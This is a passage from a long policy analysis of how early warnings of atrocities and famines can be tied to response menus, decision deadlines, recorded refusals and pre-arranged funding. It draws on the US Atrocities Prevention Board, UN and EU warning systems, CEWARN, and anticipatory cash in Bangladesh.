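The drafters can solve this by splitting the option in two. In June, the regional organisation names the police units, inspects the airfields and drafts the mandate. This costs perhaps $1 million, which the organisation can afford to lose. If these preparations cut the lead time from 20 weeks to three, leaders can wait until 24 October to decide on the deployment itself, provided the money is already committed. This puts George and Holl's idea of rising readiness into practice. An early, doubtful warning is enough to justify shortening a step's lead time, even when only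 a later, stronger warning could justify taking the step.

By October, the observers, the mediation and the warning of sanctions are in use together, as the museum's findings on combined tools would suggest. The mediator also has to appear impartial, so the threat comes from the foreign government and applies to the same conduct by either party. Bellamy (2011) warns in *Mass Atrocities and Armed Conflict* that people trained in conflict prevention may treat all sides as morally equivalent even when one of them is preparing a massacre. A rule about conduct addresses this danger because it applies to both parties but penalizes only a party that breaks it.

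The menu omits a sudden cut in aid, although it looks mild and nonviolent. The World Peace Foundation's *Assessing the Anti-Atrocity Toolbox* warns that abrupt changes in aid can alter the balance between warring sides and expose different groups of civilians to attack. What an option costs to carry out is therefore a poor guide to its place on the menu if it could do great harm.

The museum found hardly any studies of scenarios such as contested elections, though its longer list of 170 reports in *Peace operations* includes Fjelde and Smidt's 2022 article on peacekeepers and electoral violence. So the menu's drafters would have to rely mainly on what they knew about the country.

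### When the prepared options do not fit

The task force objected to fixed responses because atrocities differ too much, and that objection applies to a menu as well. Suppose that in the invented case the army starts killing opposition supporters and the youth groups hardly matter. Half the menu is then lost, because the president expels the observers and refuses consent for the police, and mediation between the parties does not restrain the army. The extra reporting, the warning and the asset freezes remain, with different names in the files.

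The Carr Center and the army institute accept that every mass killing needs a tailored response. They learned about the problem of rigidity from their planning group's early framework, which relied so much on procedure and existing military doctrine that Sewall had to rethink it around what was distinctive about these missions. Planners can still prepare components in advance, such as legal files, lead times and agreements with partners, then choose the target and which components to combine when they know the case. The templates in the 2012 handbook are also meant to be adapted.

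Bellamy compares the main proposals for preventing wars and atrocities and finds that they contain nearly the same measures, but he notes that a common list cannot show the right balance of measures for a particular country. He would not shorten the list, because policymakers usually have too few options already.

Tailoring works well for variations that planners can foresee, such as state violence against opponents. The drafters in this example should therefore have written a second version of the menu for that case in May. Tailoring helps less with events unlike earlier ones. The museum cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, where the atrocities came in a war between states and the sanctions went far beyond almost anything in the earlier cases. Planners who had prepared asset freezes would have saved some time, but they could not have learned from the record what sanctions on that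 scale would do.

### When officials choose the mildest option

A menu can also help a cautious minister avoid harder decisions. In the invented case, he approves the extra reporting in June, tells parliament that he has acted, and takes none of the other options. For a while this looks like a sensible first step, and it may be one if the probability of the threat is low.

The last column of the menu is meant to separate the two cases. Once youth groups drill with weapons in two districts, the minister has to choose a further option or record his reasons for refusing. It also helps to give each mild option a date by which it should have had an effect. If the parties have not changed their behaviour in response to the warning by 18 October, officials must at least start on the sanctions files or explain why they haven't.

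Countable conditions are harder for a minister to evade than a phrase such as "serious deterioration", although he can still argue about whether machetes are weapons or whether two villages belong to one district. Evasion is harder still if someone outside his office certifies that the conditions have been met. Even then he can refuse to go beyond the mildest option, but because the conditions are in writing, he has to say that he is staying there by choice.

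Each option needs conditions for ending it. If the conditions only allow for escalation, a leader would again fear being drawn in and might refuse even the first step. Conditions for ending an option also give the people the government wants to influence a reason to change their conduct, which is presumably why the former officials thought it so important to state how sanctions would end.

### Who should write the menu

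Intelligence analysts know the most about the warning signs, but American analysts traditionally do not recommend policy. An analyst who has argued for sending police has a personal stake in the forecast that would justify sending them, and a minister who dislikes the proposal can dismiss the forecast as advocacy. The custom protects the analysis, but it also helps explain why so many warnings come without response options.

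Joint drafting fills in the table without breaking the custom. Analysts list the warning signs, identify the likely perpetrators and estimate how they would react to each option. They can report that a freeze would hurt two of the six financiers without advising anyone to impose it. Diplomats, police planners and finance officials supply the actions, costs and lead times. Lawyers check the legal authority for each action, and political leaders choose among them. The planning team in the 2012 handbook would be well suited to this work. Analysts who spend months on such a team may come to share its preferences, so a colleague outside the team should judge whether a sign has appeared.

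Someone also has to keep the entries current. The Alliance for Peacebuilding reports in a 2026 assessment of the American law on atrocity prevention that the government has eliminated key offices and staff that worked on prevention. If an entry assigns its action to one of those offices, nobody is there to carry it out.

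## Fixing when someone must decide

A minister with an up-to-date menu of response options can still put off choosing. A decision point makes delay harder by settling six things in advance: who can call the meeting, when it must reach a decision, what papers it needs, who has authority to choose, what goes into the written record, and when the next review falls. To see how these fit together in the invented election of 14 November 2027, suppose that on Monday 23 August the embassy reports youth groups drilling with weapons in two districts, and that nobody has yet approved the mediator.

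| Part | Rule for the election | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Convening | The ambassador, or any one member of a committee from three ministries, can call the meeting | A chairman who prefers to wait blocks it |
| Deadline | The committee meets by 27 August and the minister chooses by 10 September | Options expire while officials ask for more facts |
| Papers | By 26 August: the forecast as a probability, the options still open, the likely result of doing nothing, any dissent | The meeting turns into a general briefing |
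| Authority | The foreign minister approves anything up to $10 million, the prime minister anything above | Everyone in the room can only recommend |
| Record | One signed page with the option chosen or refused, the reasons and the forecast used | Nobody can tell later who declined to act, or why |
| Next review | 17 September, or at once if attacks kill ten people in a week | A refusal in August becomes permanent by neglect |

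The deadline follows from the latest start dates in the menu. By 23 August, the latest start date for observers has passed. Mediation is the next option to expire, on 10 September, so the minister has 18 days. A meeting on 27 August uses four of them and leaves two weeks for him to ask for more facts or postpone once. If the committee waited a month, it would meet on 23 September, after the latest start dates for both mediation and the sanctions warning.

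A recorded refusal may be the right decision. The minister might write that the groups consist of forty men with a few old rifles, and that he will approve the mediator if the groups appear in a third district. Colleagues can then check his description of the groups, and the embassy knows to watch for them in other districts.

The rules also have to cover a missed deadline, because otherwise a minister can avoid a recorded refusal by not signing. If the minister has not signed by the end of 10 September, the committee's secretary could record a refusal in the minister's name or send the file to the prime minister.

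### Calendar reviews and event reviews

A calendar review takes place on a fixed date, while an event review starts when something on an agreed list of triggers occurs. Calendar reviews alone are not enough for a fast crisis. In Kuwait, nine days passed between alert level II and the invasion. A monthly meeting would have had about a 30% chance of falling within that period, and a meeting held twice a year about a 5% chance.

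Event reviews, by contrast, depend on somebody noticing the event and admitting that it counts. A country can also get steadily worse for two years without any single event that meets a trigger. Calendar reviews help with both problems because officials can go through the list of triggers and check whether they have missed one. Fixed dates also help analysts. Brante, De Franco and colleagues (2011), in *Worse, Not Better?*, a paper on early warning in the European Union, point out that forecasts can become less relevant when decision-makers don't tell experts what information they need and when.

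### A warning that Washington has to answer

An event review never starts if a supervisor does not pass on the report of the event. To address this, the Genocide Prevention Task Force proposed a "mass atrocities alert channel" in Recommendation 2-4. It was modeled on the State Department's dissent channel, through which diplomats can send disagreements with policy to senior officials. According to the early-warning chapter published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, an American official in the field could use the alert channel if they judged that there was a significant risk of genocide or massive atrocities in the near term and found the normal lines of reporting blocked.

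The message would go directly to the two co-chairs of the proposed Atrocities Prevention Committee, one at the National Security Council and one at the State Department, and to a senior official in the sender's own agency. Washington would have to send a prompt reply addressing the concerns, and the committee would have to discuss the message immediately. The task force expected officials to use the channel rarely, as a last resort. It set no specific deadline for the reply and did not require the committee to make a decision.

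The United Nations' handling of Rwanda shows why who considers a warning matters as much as whether it gets a reply. *The Evolution of Mass Atrocity Early Warning in the UN Secretariat* (McLoughlin, Gifkins and Bellamy, 2023) recounts how Roméo Dallaire, the peacekeepers' commander, learned in January 1994 that a militia was training to kill Tutsis. He cabled the UN's peacekeeping department in New York and asked to find and seize the militia's weapons. Officials met in haste and exchanged many cables with him over the next few days, so he did get answers. But the department wanted the peace agreement to succeed and opposed any step outside the mission's mandate. It kept the decision to itself and did not convey the gravity of the warning to the Secretary-General or the Security Council.

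A duty to reply would have added little in Dallaire's case. He needed a reader outside the department whose policy the warning threatened, and Recommendation 2-4 provides one by sending the message to an interagency committee. Even that might not have been enough. McLoughlin and his co-authors doubt that passing the cable on would have made much difference, given that nobody had assessed the risk of genocide.

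### Practising the choice

In a decision rehearsal, the people who will have to make a decision practise it beforehand. For the invented election, the foreign minister, the finance minister and the ambassador could meet for two hours in early June. An organiser gives them a mock report of armed drilling, a forecast of 40% and the real menu. They have half an hour to choose an option or sign a refusal. Then the organiser tells them that the president has threatened to close the embassy, and they choose again.

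The rehearsal would reveal gaps while officials can still fix them. The finance minister may discover that his lawyers need evidence the embassy has never collected, or the ambassador may find that he and the foreign minister understand "drilling with weapons" differently. The ministers would also have to consider what they would accept as sufficient warning, at a time when no ally is pressing them and their decisions have no consequences.

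Military exercises seldom give policymakers practice in deciding. In Central Command's July 1990 exercise, the staff practised how to fight, but the president's advisers got no practice in deciding whether to threaten Saddam. The Obama administration's *A Comprehensive Strategy and New Tools to Prevent and Respond to Atrocities*, a 2012 White House fact sheet, committed the Defense Department to routine exercises with mass atrocity scenarios. These had the same limitation, since their purpose was to test operational concepts.

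The case for rehearsing leaders' decisions rests on this kind of reasoning rather than on a record of results. In practice, ministers may send their deputies and miss what the rehearsal teaches. A scenario can also mislead if the real crisis takes another form, for example if the army rather than the youth groups started the killing.

### What the United States adopted

The Obama administration adopted the task force's idea of a standing committee and set a schedule for its meetings and reviews. The 2012 fact sheet announced an Atrocities Prevention Board of officials at assistant secretary level or higher from eleven departments, agencies and offices. The Board would meet at least monthly, and also whenever an urgent situation arose. The deputies would review its work at least twice a year and their superiors, the Principals Committee, once a year.

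The administration adopted the alert channel with changes. Departments would have to let individuals send the Board unreported information about atrocities, including analysis that a superior had blocked, without harm to their careers. The changes added protection from retaliation and opened the channel to people other than officials in the field. But the fact sheet omits the duty to reply and the immediate discussion, the obligations that Recommendation 2-4 would have placed on Washington.

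Four years later, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13729* (2016) formalized the Board's rules. It kept the calendar and set a 30 April deadline for the chair's annual report to the president, which the fact sheet had already promised. It does not mention alert channels. The Board had to meet "as needed" about emerging threats, and it could ask the deputies to convene. Both provisions require someone to decide first that a meeting is necessary, so neither is the automatic review that the task force wanted under Recommendation 2-5.

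The order required two fixed responses to a warning. If the intelligence agencies judged a country to be at high or substantial risk, the State Department and USAID had to offer training in atrocity prevention to every officer going there. If the Board found an acute risk and the deputies agreed, the agencies had to free resources for a surge of intelligence collection. Both steps are cheap and harmless enough to be automatic, although the second depends on two decisions by officials.

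Congress then gave the arrangement some support in law. Kaufman (2020), in *Legislating Atrocity Prevention*, argues that naming the Board for the first time in a statute other than a spending bill increased its legitimacy and that of any successor. But the passage on meetings in the U.S. Congress' *Elie Wiesel Genocide and Atrocities Prevention Act of 2018* (2019) is weak. It expresses a nonbinding "sense of Congress" that officials should meet regularly to monitor risks. An earlier version, according to the summary in ProPublica's *Elie Wiesel Genocide and Atrocities Prevention Act of 2018*, would have had the president instruct the State Department to set up a Mass Atrocities Task Force. The final Act has no such instruction and no trigger for a review.

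The Elie Wiesel Act's firmest deadline is for reporting to Congress. The president had to submit a report within 180 days of enactment and then annually for six years. The first report arrived after 241 days, about two months late, according to the American Society of International Law's *Implementing the Genocide Convention at the Domestic Level*. JTA's *Trump submits first report mandated under Elie Wiesel Genocide and Atrocities Prevention* (2019) reported that it marked the launch of the Board's successor, the Atrocity Early Warning Task Force.

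Nine months later, the Prevention and Protection Working Group, a coalition of human rights, religious and peace organisations, was still asking for a link between warning and response. *Civil Society Recommendations*, which the group produced, urged the new task force to create a formal process with agreed standards for deciding when a country was at increased risk. Such a finding would oblige the task force to notify the relevant departments and coordinate the response. The request suggests that no such process was visibly working.

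There is less evidence about the strategy on atrocities that the Biden administration issued in 2022. JNS's *US State Department submits annual report for Atrocities Prevention Act* says that one of the annual reports to Congress described new use of a U.S. Atrocity Risk Assessment Framework. A common framework can make assessments easier to compare, but its use does not show that a high score required anyone to meet. For the Board, the order and the Act, the texts establish that a warning did not automatically trigger a policy review.

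The 2025 cuts removed much of the staff who supported even the calendar. FCNL (2025), a Quaker lobbying group, reported that the State Department had told Congress it planned to abolish the Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations, which had served as the task force's secretariat. Former officials told Human Rights Watch (2025) that some of the Office of Global Criminal Justice's work would probably move to the department's legal adviser, whose office does not make policy. The department's spokeswoman said in The Hill's *Rubio targets democracy and human rights bureau in State Department shakeup* that an office could disappear from the organisation chart without its operations ending. By April 2026, however, an essay from the University of Notre Dame (2026) concluded that President Trump had dismantled most of the government's capacity for prevention.

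The text of the law is most of what remains. The Act's policy statement and its training requirement for diplomats do not expire, but as first enacted, the Act required its last annual report in 2025. JURIST's *Reports of Atrocity Prevention’s Death Are Exaggerated* (2026) describes a narrow and shrinking opening for further work if advocates present that work as serving the national interest. It notes that development, education and institution-building can reduce the risk of atrocities without being labelled atrocity prevention. Such programmes may well help, but they do not replace a body that is required to respond to a warning.

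### The European Union's cycle

By 2011, researchers in Europe were treating response options as part of a warning. *Walk the Talk* (Montanaro and Schünemann, 2011) recommended an early warning system for the EU that would collect information, explain how a conflict was developing, forecast where it might go and present decision-makers with options. Montanaro and Schünemann had interviewed officials from the EU, its member states, NATO and West Africa's regional organisation, and found that the EU still decided case by case. Its sources of warning were scattered and poorly connected to any procedure for preventive action.

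The EU later set up a conflict early warning system that works as a repeating cycle:

- Staff scan for countries at risk, using a statistical index together with intelligence and expert judgement.
- Officials choose a small number of countries as priorities.
- Country specialists in Brussels and in the EU's delegation abroad write a shared assessment, with options for prevention.
- Staff monitor what the EU does about the assessment and how the risk changes.

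This is a calendar review, and the third step gives it something the American watchlist lacked. Its value as a decision point depends on who does the follow-up. If the specialists who wrote the options also report on progress, they can describe what the EU is already doing without anyone having to refuse a new measure. A named senior official who had to answer each option by a set date would find it harder to avoid a decision that way.

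Sanctions and missions also need the agreement of member states, and both papers from 2011 list those states' differing interests among the main obstacles to early action. Brante and colleagues feared that the EU's new diplomatic service would send too many decisions to a few people at the top, and that its hierarchy would discourage junior officials from sending inconvenient warnings. They wanted delegations and special representatives to have responsibility for civilian preventive action. In the invented election, this would be like letting the ambassador approve the mediator without waiting for the minister. They wrote as the service was starting, so they were predicting its problems from its design and had no record of its performance to study.

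### Better warning at the United Nations

The UN is the clearest case of warnings improving without responses improving as much. McLoughlin and his co-authors studied the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, which can warn of atrocities but depends on the Security Council for troops and mandates. They traced the history of its warning offices since the 1980s and compared four crises, one from each decade since the 1990s.

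The UN's first warning office opened in the late 1980s with a staff of forty, often fell to half that number, and closed in 1992. In 2006, an oversight report found that political desk officers had about 90 minutes a day for monitoring and research, or 18 minutes for each of the five countries they covered. The Secretary-General then asked for 96 more posts, and the General Assembly approved 49. In 2009 the UN's adviser on genocide developed a framework for assessing the risk of genocide, and by 2014 a joint office had extended it to other atrocities.

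| Crisis | Warning within the Secretariat | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 1994 | Ample information from the field but no analysis of the risk of genocide | The peacekeeping department did not take the warning to the Security Council |
| Darfur, 2003–04 | Little information for six months, then two departments disagreed about the nature of the violence | Western governments gave priority to separate peace talks in Sudan |
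| Côte d'Ivoire, 2010–11 | Two special advisers warned publicly, using the genocide framework | The Council added 2,000 personnel and then authorised force to protect civilians |
| Ethiopia, 2020–21 | Staff knew the risks well before the war, and the advisers warned publicly as it began | The Council discussed the war under "any other business" and issued a press statement in April 2021 |

The researchers conclude that poor warning contributed to the failures in Rwanda and Darfur, but that in Ethiopia political will was missing. In a shorter version, *Mass Atrocity Early Warning in the UN Secretariat*, McLoughlin and Gifkins (2023) judge that responses over the previous decade looked more like the one in Ethiopia than the one in Côte d'Ivoire.

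Four cases, chosen to illustrate stages in the Secretariat's development, cannot show the average effect of better warning. The crises also differed in other ways. Côte d'Ivoire already had a peacekeeping mission that could report events as they happened, and African regional organisations pressed the Council to act. Ethiopia's government campaigned against outside interference and expelled seven senior UN officials. "Political will" also explains little, since it leaves open why Council members held back. The study's Ethiopian case does show, however, that an accurate and timely warning can fail to produce a response.

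The UN's meeting schedule may be part of the reason. A 2013 initiative introduced quarterly reviews, where staff from different departments discussed countries at risk, and "horizon scanning" briefings, which brought such cases to the Security Council. After later reforms, the reviews became monthly but the briefings stopped, so the Council, which had the power to decide, lost a regular occasion to hear the staff's warnings. When an item is raised under "any other business", Council members can express concern and move on. A required vote on Ethiopia would have made them take a position, though it is impossible to know whether it would have led to action.

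### When meetings replace action

Required meetings can become a routine in which officials exchange news, note their concern and feel they have done something. The best evidence for this objection comes from an expert committee's review of the Atrocities Prevention Board after four years of work. *A Necessary Good* (Brown, Finkel and colleagues, 2016) found that the Board was at its best when it produced new ideas about emerging crises, and that its usefulness "declined precipitously" when it served mainly to share information. The committee included people with experience inside government, but its summary reports a judgement and does not count decisions.

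Reports can become routine in the same way. The Prevention and Protection Working Group complained that the first report under the Elie Wiesel Act omitted the required assessment of current atrocities and of what the government had done about them. The government also kept its list of at-risk countries secret. It had met its duty to report, though late, but the public had no way to see which warnings it had declined to act on.

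The reply to the objection is that officials find it harder to refuse on the record than to stay silent. Montanaro and Schünemann argue that good early warning puts pressure on policymakers because they can less plausibly claim later that they did not know. The Genocide Prevention Task Force believed that some officials avoid warnings because ignorance is easier to defend. If so, having to sign should matter to them. There is also some evidence that regular meetings can direct attention to neglected places. Brown and colleagues credit monthly intelligence updates with helping the Board interest other agencies in crises that few people were following.

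None of this evidence tests recorded refusals. The American documents of 2012, 2016 and 2019 require meetings and reports, but none requires an official to choose an option or sign a refusal by a deadline. The disappointing results are therefore evidence against meetings that can end without a decision, and the reply remains unproven. The objection has better evidence so far, because people have seen routine meetings lose their value, whereas the case for signed refusals is based on what officials say about blame.

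A signed refusal in a classified file would probably change little, since the minister could expect that nobody outside his department would read it. He would have more reason to take care if a legislative committee received the refusal within a month, even in confidence, and could call him to explain it.

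## Arranging money and authority before the warning

A minister can choose an option on time and still lack the means to carry it out. In the invented election, the foreign minister has until 10 September to start the mediation, because the mediator needs three weeks to get into place. If he signs that day but the finance ministry takes six weeks to release the $1 million, preparations start on 22 October and the mediator begins work on 12 November, two days before the vote.

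Staffing and legal problems can cause similar delays. The only mediator both parties trust may be busy in another country, or the ministry's lawyers may find that it cannot pay a regional organisation without a vote in parliament. Pre-arranged finance, which a government or donor commits before a crisis and releases when events meet an agreed trigger, removes one of these obstacles. Somebody also needs authority to spend the money, or it will sit unused while officials ask for permission.

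One way to supply money and authority is to let the people who notice a threat respond to it themselves, as an East African system for preventing cattle raids has done. For floods and droughts, humanitarian agencies have tried agreeing on a forecast, a plan and a budget in advance, so that aid can start without a new decision.

### From field report to local response

The East African system is CEWARN, the Conflict Early Warning and Response Mechanism. It dates from 2002 and belongs to IGAD, the regional organisation for the Horn of Africa. It has concentrated on armed cattle raids and fights over water and pasture near borders, for example where Ethiopia, Kenya, South Sudan and Uganda meet. Reynolds and Wepundi (2016), in *A Performance Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Sustainability of USAID Kenya*, assessed CEWARN for the American aid agency after interviewing 106 people about it and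 two other IGAD programmes.

Until mid-2014, a field monitor who heard that a raid was likely went first to the local peace committee, whose members included community groups and district officials. If the committee thought the threat was serious and that it could deal with it, it planned a response. This might be a meeting between the two communities, or a request from the district official to the police. The committee or the monitor passed larger problems to a national unit, which could in turn ask CEWARN's secretariat in Addis Ababa for help across a border. The evaluation gives these response times:

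| Who responded | What they could do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and peace committee | Hold talks, call in local police | The same day, if necessary |
| National unit | Organise a larger response, often with police or soldiers | Days, in some cases |
| CEWARN secretariat, without new money | Bring officials from both sides of a border together | About a week, if the right staff were in the office |
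| CEWARN secretariat, with new money | Make a grant | Months |

The times come from participants' memories. Many of the monitors interviewed had recently lost their contracts, which may have made them view the old system more favorably. But people who disagreed about much else described the same difference between local action and regional money, and nobody from the member states could recall the secretariat being first to spot a case that needed a rapid response.

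The monitors also sent their reports to a national research institute, which entered them into a regional database, but any analysis took months to come back. The local response worked because it did not depend on that analysis. A monitor could see why his own information mattered and take it to someone with the power to act.

Police and soldiers were already on the government's payroll, but a community group needed money for transport and food before it could bring elders together. Reynolds and Wepundi found that the lack of quick money for these groups biased fast local responses towards force, and people they interviewed feared that security forces acting alone would commit excesses.

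In August 2015, after violence between communities on the border between Kenya and South Sudan, government forces moved in, and raiders from South Sudan allegedly killed a Kenyan police officer. Local officials from the two countries then met to ease tensions, and a court later jailed three suspects for a year. The officials may have prevented revenge attacks, but they acted only after the fighting had started.

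Evidence that the system reduced violence overall is weaker. Uganda's army used monitors' reports to decide where to collect weapons in Karamoja, in the north-east, and four of five people interviewed there said the region had become much more stable. But the disarmament campaign involved far more than early warning, and cattle raids later returned. The evaluators thought CEWARN might have saved hundreds or thousands of lives, but acknowledged that any reduction in deaths was hard to quantify.

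### A rapid fund that took months

CEWARN had pre-arranged finance. Several donors paid into its Rapid Response Fund, which was meant to support urgent work to prevent or contain violence. But the fastest grant anyone could remember took months. The secretariat had too few people to assess proposals quickly, and alerts could go unanswered while staff were travelling or on leave.

The secretariat tried to solve this by placing about $10,000 with each national unit, close to the people who needed it. That would have paid for many meetings between elders. But the units struggled to account for their spending, which made it hard for the secretariat to replenish the money.

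The same problem affected CEWARN's other funds. By the time of the evaluation, CEWARN had received only $500,000 of a $1.6 million American award, partly because it was slow to meet the donor's accounting rules. It could not close its own accounts until the national units had sent theirs. When another IGAD programme was late with its accounts, CEWARN's money stopped as well. Planning was also slow. CEWARN's director met the American aid agency more than 15 times between September 2013 and June 2014, and approval came in January 2015.

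It is unclear how much money the fund had left. An American official told the evaluators that the fund had received no new money since 2012. The Austrian Development Agency's project record, *Beitrag zum Rapid Response Fund (RRF)*, lists a €600,000 contribution running from December 2012 to February 2017. Both accounts can be right only if Austria paid at the very start of that period or held the money back.

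In mid-2014 the regional system stopped working. The secretariat ended the monitors' contracts to move to a new design, in which organisations would collect data instead of individual monitors and each country would have five research institutes instead of one. It ran out of money for the old system before it had enough to test the new one. When the evaluators visited in 2015, CEWARN's monitors in Ethiopia had collected no data for four or five months, and those in the other three countries had been idle for nearly a year. Kenya kept a working system because it had a second source of money, the UN Development Programme, which helped it hire its own peace monitors.

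Reynolds and Wepundi proposed moving the regional money to a financial office in each country. The national unit could then approve urgent grants itself, provided the office sent in accounts every quarter. This is a sensible division of labour, since money meant to prevent a raid has to arrive before it, while officials can check the receipts later. The arrangement would still fail if the accounts were late, so the office would also have to help small community groups with their paperwork.

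The fund's second phase has kept a regional committee that includes donors, IGAD staff, national units and community organisations, according to CEWERU Uganda's *The IGAD/CEWARN Rapid Reponse Fund Phase 11 Implemented in Uganda*. At meetings in May and November 2022, the committee awarded Uganda €154,324 for five projects, each lasting three to six months. Four projects covered work such as local dialogues, peace committees and training for women mediators, and the fifth covered writing the national unit's five-year plan. Unless the fund has a quicker route for emergencies, a community that missed the May meeting had to wait almost six months for the next one.

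Funding procedures can be quick. A community organisation told Oxfam that a committee of local groups in Uganda had made flood grants from an emergency fund within 12 hours, so that help arrived within 72 hours. This is a participant's own account, and flood relief is easier to approve than a meeting between armed groups. People still vetted the proposals, so the speed did not depend on removing human judgement.

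### When presidents have to agree

Local committees that can calm a dispute over cattle cannot stop a president from attacking his opponents. IGAD's founding agreement commits its members not to interfere in one another's affairs, and Reynolds and Wepundi concluded that governments accepted CEWARN's direct involvement mainly in communal conflicts that could spread across a border. Kenya used the same methods against election violence but kept the formal reports inside the country.

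ECOWARN, the early warning system of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), also covers national crises. It combines field monitors with analysts at headquarters in Abuja. Nyheim (2015), in *Early warning and response to violent conflict*, places it between older systems that mainly inform headquarters and systems such as CEWARN, where the monitor and the responder are often the same person. ECOWARN's analysts propose responses, which is an advantage over issuing an alert alone. But Nyheim notes that the proposals may not match what ECOWAS can do and that its response mechanisms are slow.

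A warning has to reach the member governments before ECOWAS can take serious measures. Its Mediation and Security Council can authorise political or military intervention by a two-thirds vote, so one reluctant government cannot block it. The Gambia's crisis of 2016–17 shows what that authority can achieve. President Yahya Jammeh lost an election and accepted the result, but rejected it on 9 December. West African presidents tried to persuade him to leave and threatened force. Their troops entered the country on 19 January, and he went into exile two days later.

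That was a quick response for a regional organisation, but it is weak evidence about early warning, because Jammeh announced his refusal on television and no monitoring was needed to detect it. He was also isolated, and Senegal, which surrounds his small country on three sides, was ready to supply many of the troops.

The African Union's Continental Early Warning System depends even more on decisions by senior leaders. Analysts in Addis Ababa report to the head of the AU's commission, who can alert the 15 governments on the AU's Peace and Security Council to a danger. The AU's founding treaty allows intervention against war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, but the Assembly of heads of state must decide whether to intervene.

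The crisis in Burundi tested this arrangement in December 2015, after months of killings over President Pierre Nkurunziza's third term. The Peace and Security Council authorised 5,000 troops and gave Burundi 96 hours to accept them. The council had a warning, a named option and a deadline, which is much of what a linked warning requires. Burundi refused. At the end of January the heads of state, who rank above the council, declined to send the troops without Burundi's consent, and the council could not oblige them to.

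### Somalia's late money

Warnings of famine have also failed to release money in time, even though famine seems an easier case than civil war because hardly any government openly opposes feeding hungry people. In August 2010, forecasters warned that the coming rains in Somalia would probably be poor. The rains failed, and the warnings became more urgent over the following months. Donors sharply increased their contributions only after the UN declared a famine on 20 July 2011. Nearly 260,000 people died between 2010 and 2012, according to Devex's *Early humanitarian action can save lives, money*.

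Besides money, aid agencies needed safe access and legal protection. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the famine area and had banned many agencies. The United States had listed the group as a terrorist organisation, so agencies feared prosecution if food or fees reached it. The US government eased its rules only after the famine declaration. A fund ready in August 2010 could have paid for food and transport, but it could not have made the roads safe or removed the agencies' legal risk. Lawyers could have drafted an exemption from the rules that autumn, when it would have cost almost nothing.

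Uganda's Karamoja region had a similar failure on a smaller scale a decade later. District officials had disaster committees, but the Karamoja Resilience Support Unit's *Drought Risk Management in Karamoja* reports that members saw the work as a burden on top of their main jobs, and that the lack of contingency funds made this worse. By late July 2022, the UN's humanitarian office had reported 2,465 deaths from the region's food crisis. The Unit reviewed the response and judged it late, inadequate or both.

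### Fixing the forecast, the plan and the money together

Anticipatory action is meant to prevent the kind of argument that delayed help for Somalia. Agencies agree on a forecast threshold, decide what they will do when a forecast passes it, and find a donor who promises to pay at that point. *Early Warning Early Action Mechanisms for Rapid Decision Making* (IFRC, 2014), a Red Cross and Red Crescent guide to drought in East Africa, lists the necessary parts, including triggers, flexible funding, contingency plans and a forum where people can discuss the warning and decide. If either the plan or the money is missing when the warning comes, help may still have to wait for approval or for weeks of proposals.

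The best-known test took place in Bangladesh in July 2020, along the Jamuna river. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund had agreed to pay if forecasts met a trigger with two stages:

| Stage | Forecast required | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness | A global flood model gives a better than even chance, about ten days ahead, of a flow that the river reaches roughly once in five years | Agencies check lists of families, prepare payments and move supplies |
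| Action | The national forecasting centre expects the river, within five days, to rise 85 centimetres above its official danger level | The fund releases the money and agencies start delivering aid |

Forecasts met the readiness threshold on 4 July and the action threshold on 11 July. The fund released about $5.2 million to three UN agencies. The World Food Programme sent 23,434 households 4,500 taka (about $53) each by mobile phone, roughly $1.2 million in total. Other agencies supplied animal feed, watertight storage drums and hygiene kits.

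Earlier forecasts are usually less reliable, but acting in two stages lets agencies use both early and later ones. If a forecast ten days ahead turns out to be a false alarm, agencies lose only some staff time and transport. When the more reliable forecast arrives, they can spend the remaining days delivering aid instead of compiling lists. The invented government did much the same when it spent $1 million on preparations in June so that it could postpone the decision on a $60 million police mission.

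The people who chose the threshold had decided months earlier how serious a flood had to be to warrant help, so no official had to make that decision on 11 July. Because the scheme was automatic, it would have sent the money at the wrong time if the threshold had been badly chosen.

A written plan can still fail if people don't know their part in it. Anticipation Hub's *From warnings to action* describes how the World Food Programme rehearsed a drought plan in Karamoja with national officials, districts, journalists and communities. They practised passing on the warning and went through what had to happen before the plan could start. The exercise exposed gaps before they could leave anyone hungry.

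### What the early cash achieved

The economists Ashley Pople and Ruth Hill and their colleagues evaluated the Bangladesh payments in a 2021 study published by the Centre for Disaster Protection. They compared families who received the cash with families on the same lists who missed out, mainly because the agency could not set up or verify their mobile accounts in time. Families who received the cash were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they were eating better, had lost fewer assets and had borrowed less on costly terms.

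These are good results for $53, but there are two reasons for caution. Families with a working mobile account may have been better organised or better connected than those without one, although the researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure. The comparison families also received no cash from this scheme, so most of the measured benefit could have come from having an extra $53 in a bad month, regardless of when it arrived.

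To separate the two effects, a study has to give both groups the same amount at different times, ideally with a lottery deciding who is paid first. If a family that gets cash before a flood moves its cow to higher ground, while a family that gets cash two months later has already sold its cow cheaply, the difference between them is the value of acting early. The Bangladesh study found that families who got their money sooner did slightly better, but the payments it compared were only days apart. This finding supports early payment but doesn't show how much would be lost by paying a month after the flood.

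### When the index misses the harm

Automatic schemes act when an index, such as the height of a river at one gauge, passes a threshold. They use an index because it is quick to measure and hard to dispute, but it may not match the harm the scheme is meant to prevent, a problem insurers call basis risk. A river can pass the threshold while a new embankment keeps the fields dry, so families receive money for a flood that never reaches them. It can also stay just below the threshold for a month and ruin the rice crop, and families then receive nothing.

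The second mistake did serious damage in Malawi. In the 2015–16 growing season, the government had drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that uses satellite rainfall data and a crop model to decide when to pay. About 6.5 million people needed food aid after the harvest failed, but the model's estimate of the number affected was too low to trigger a payment. A review found that the model assumed farmers were planting a slow-growing kind of maize, when many had switched to a faster one that needed rain at different times. The agency corrected the model and in November 2016 agreed to pay about $8 million, seven months after the government had declared a disaster.

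The main problem in Malawi was a factual error about farming, rather than the satellite data. Almost any farmer could have corrected the designers. Testing an index against past disasters helps, but people change their crops, houses and defences, so agencies also have to check every year whether the model still matches how people live.

Lowering the threshold would catch more disasters but also trigger more unnecessary payments. These are less wasteful than most false alarms, since a poor family can use $53 even in a year without a flood, so the earlier arithmetic justifies acting at a lower probability. But the fund is limited. If it holds $10 million and pays out $5 million each time, two payments for harmless floods will leave nothing for a severe one.

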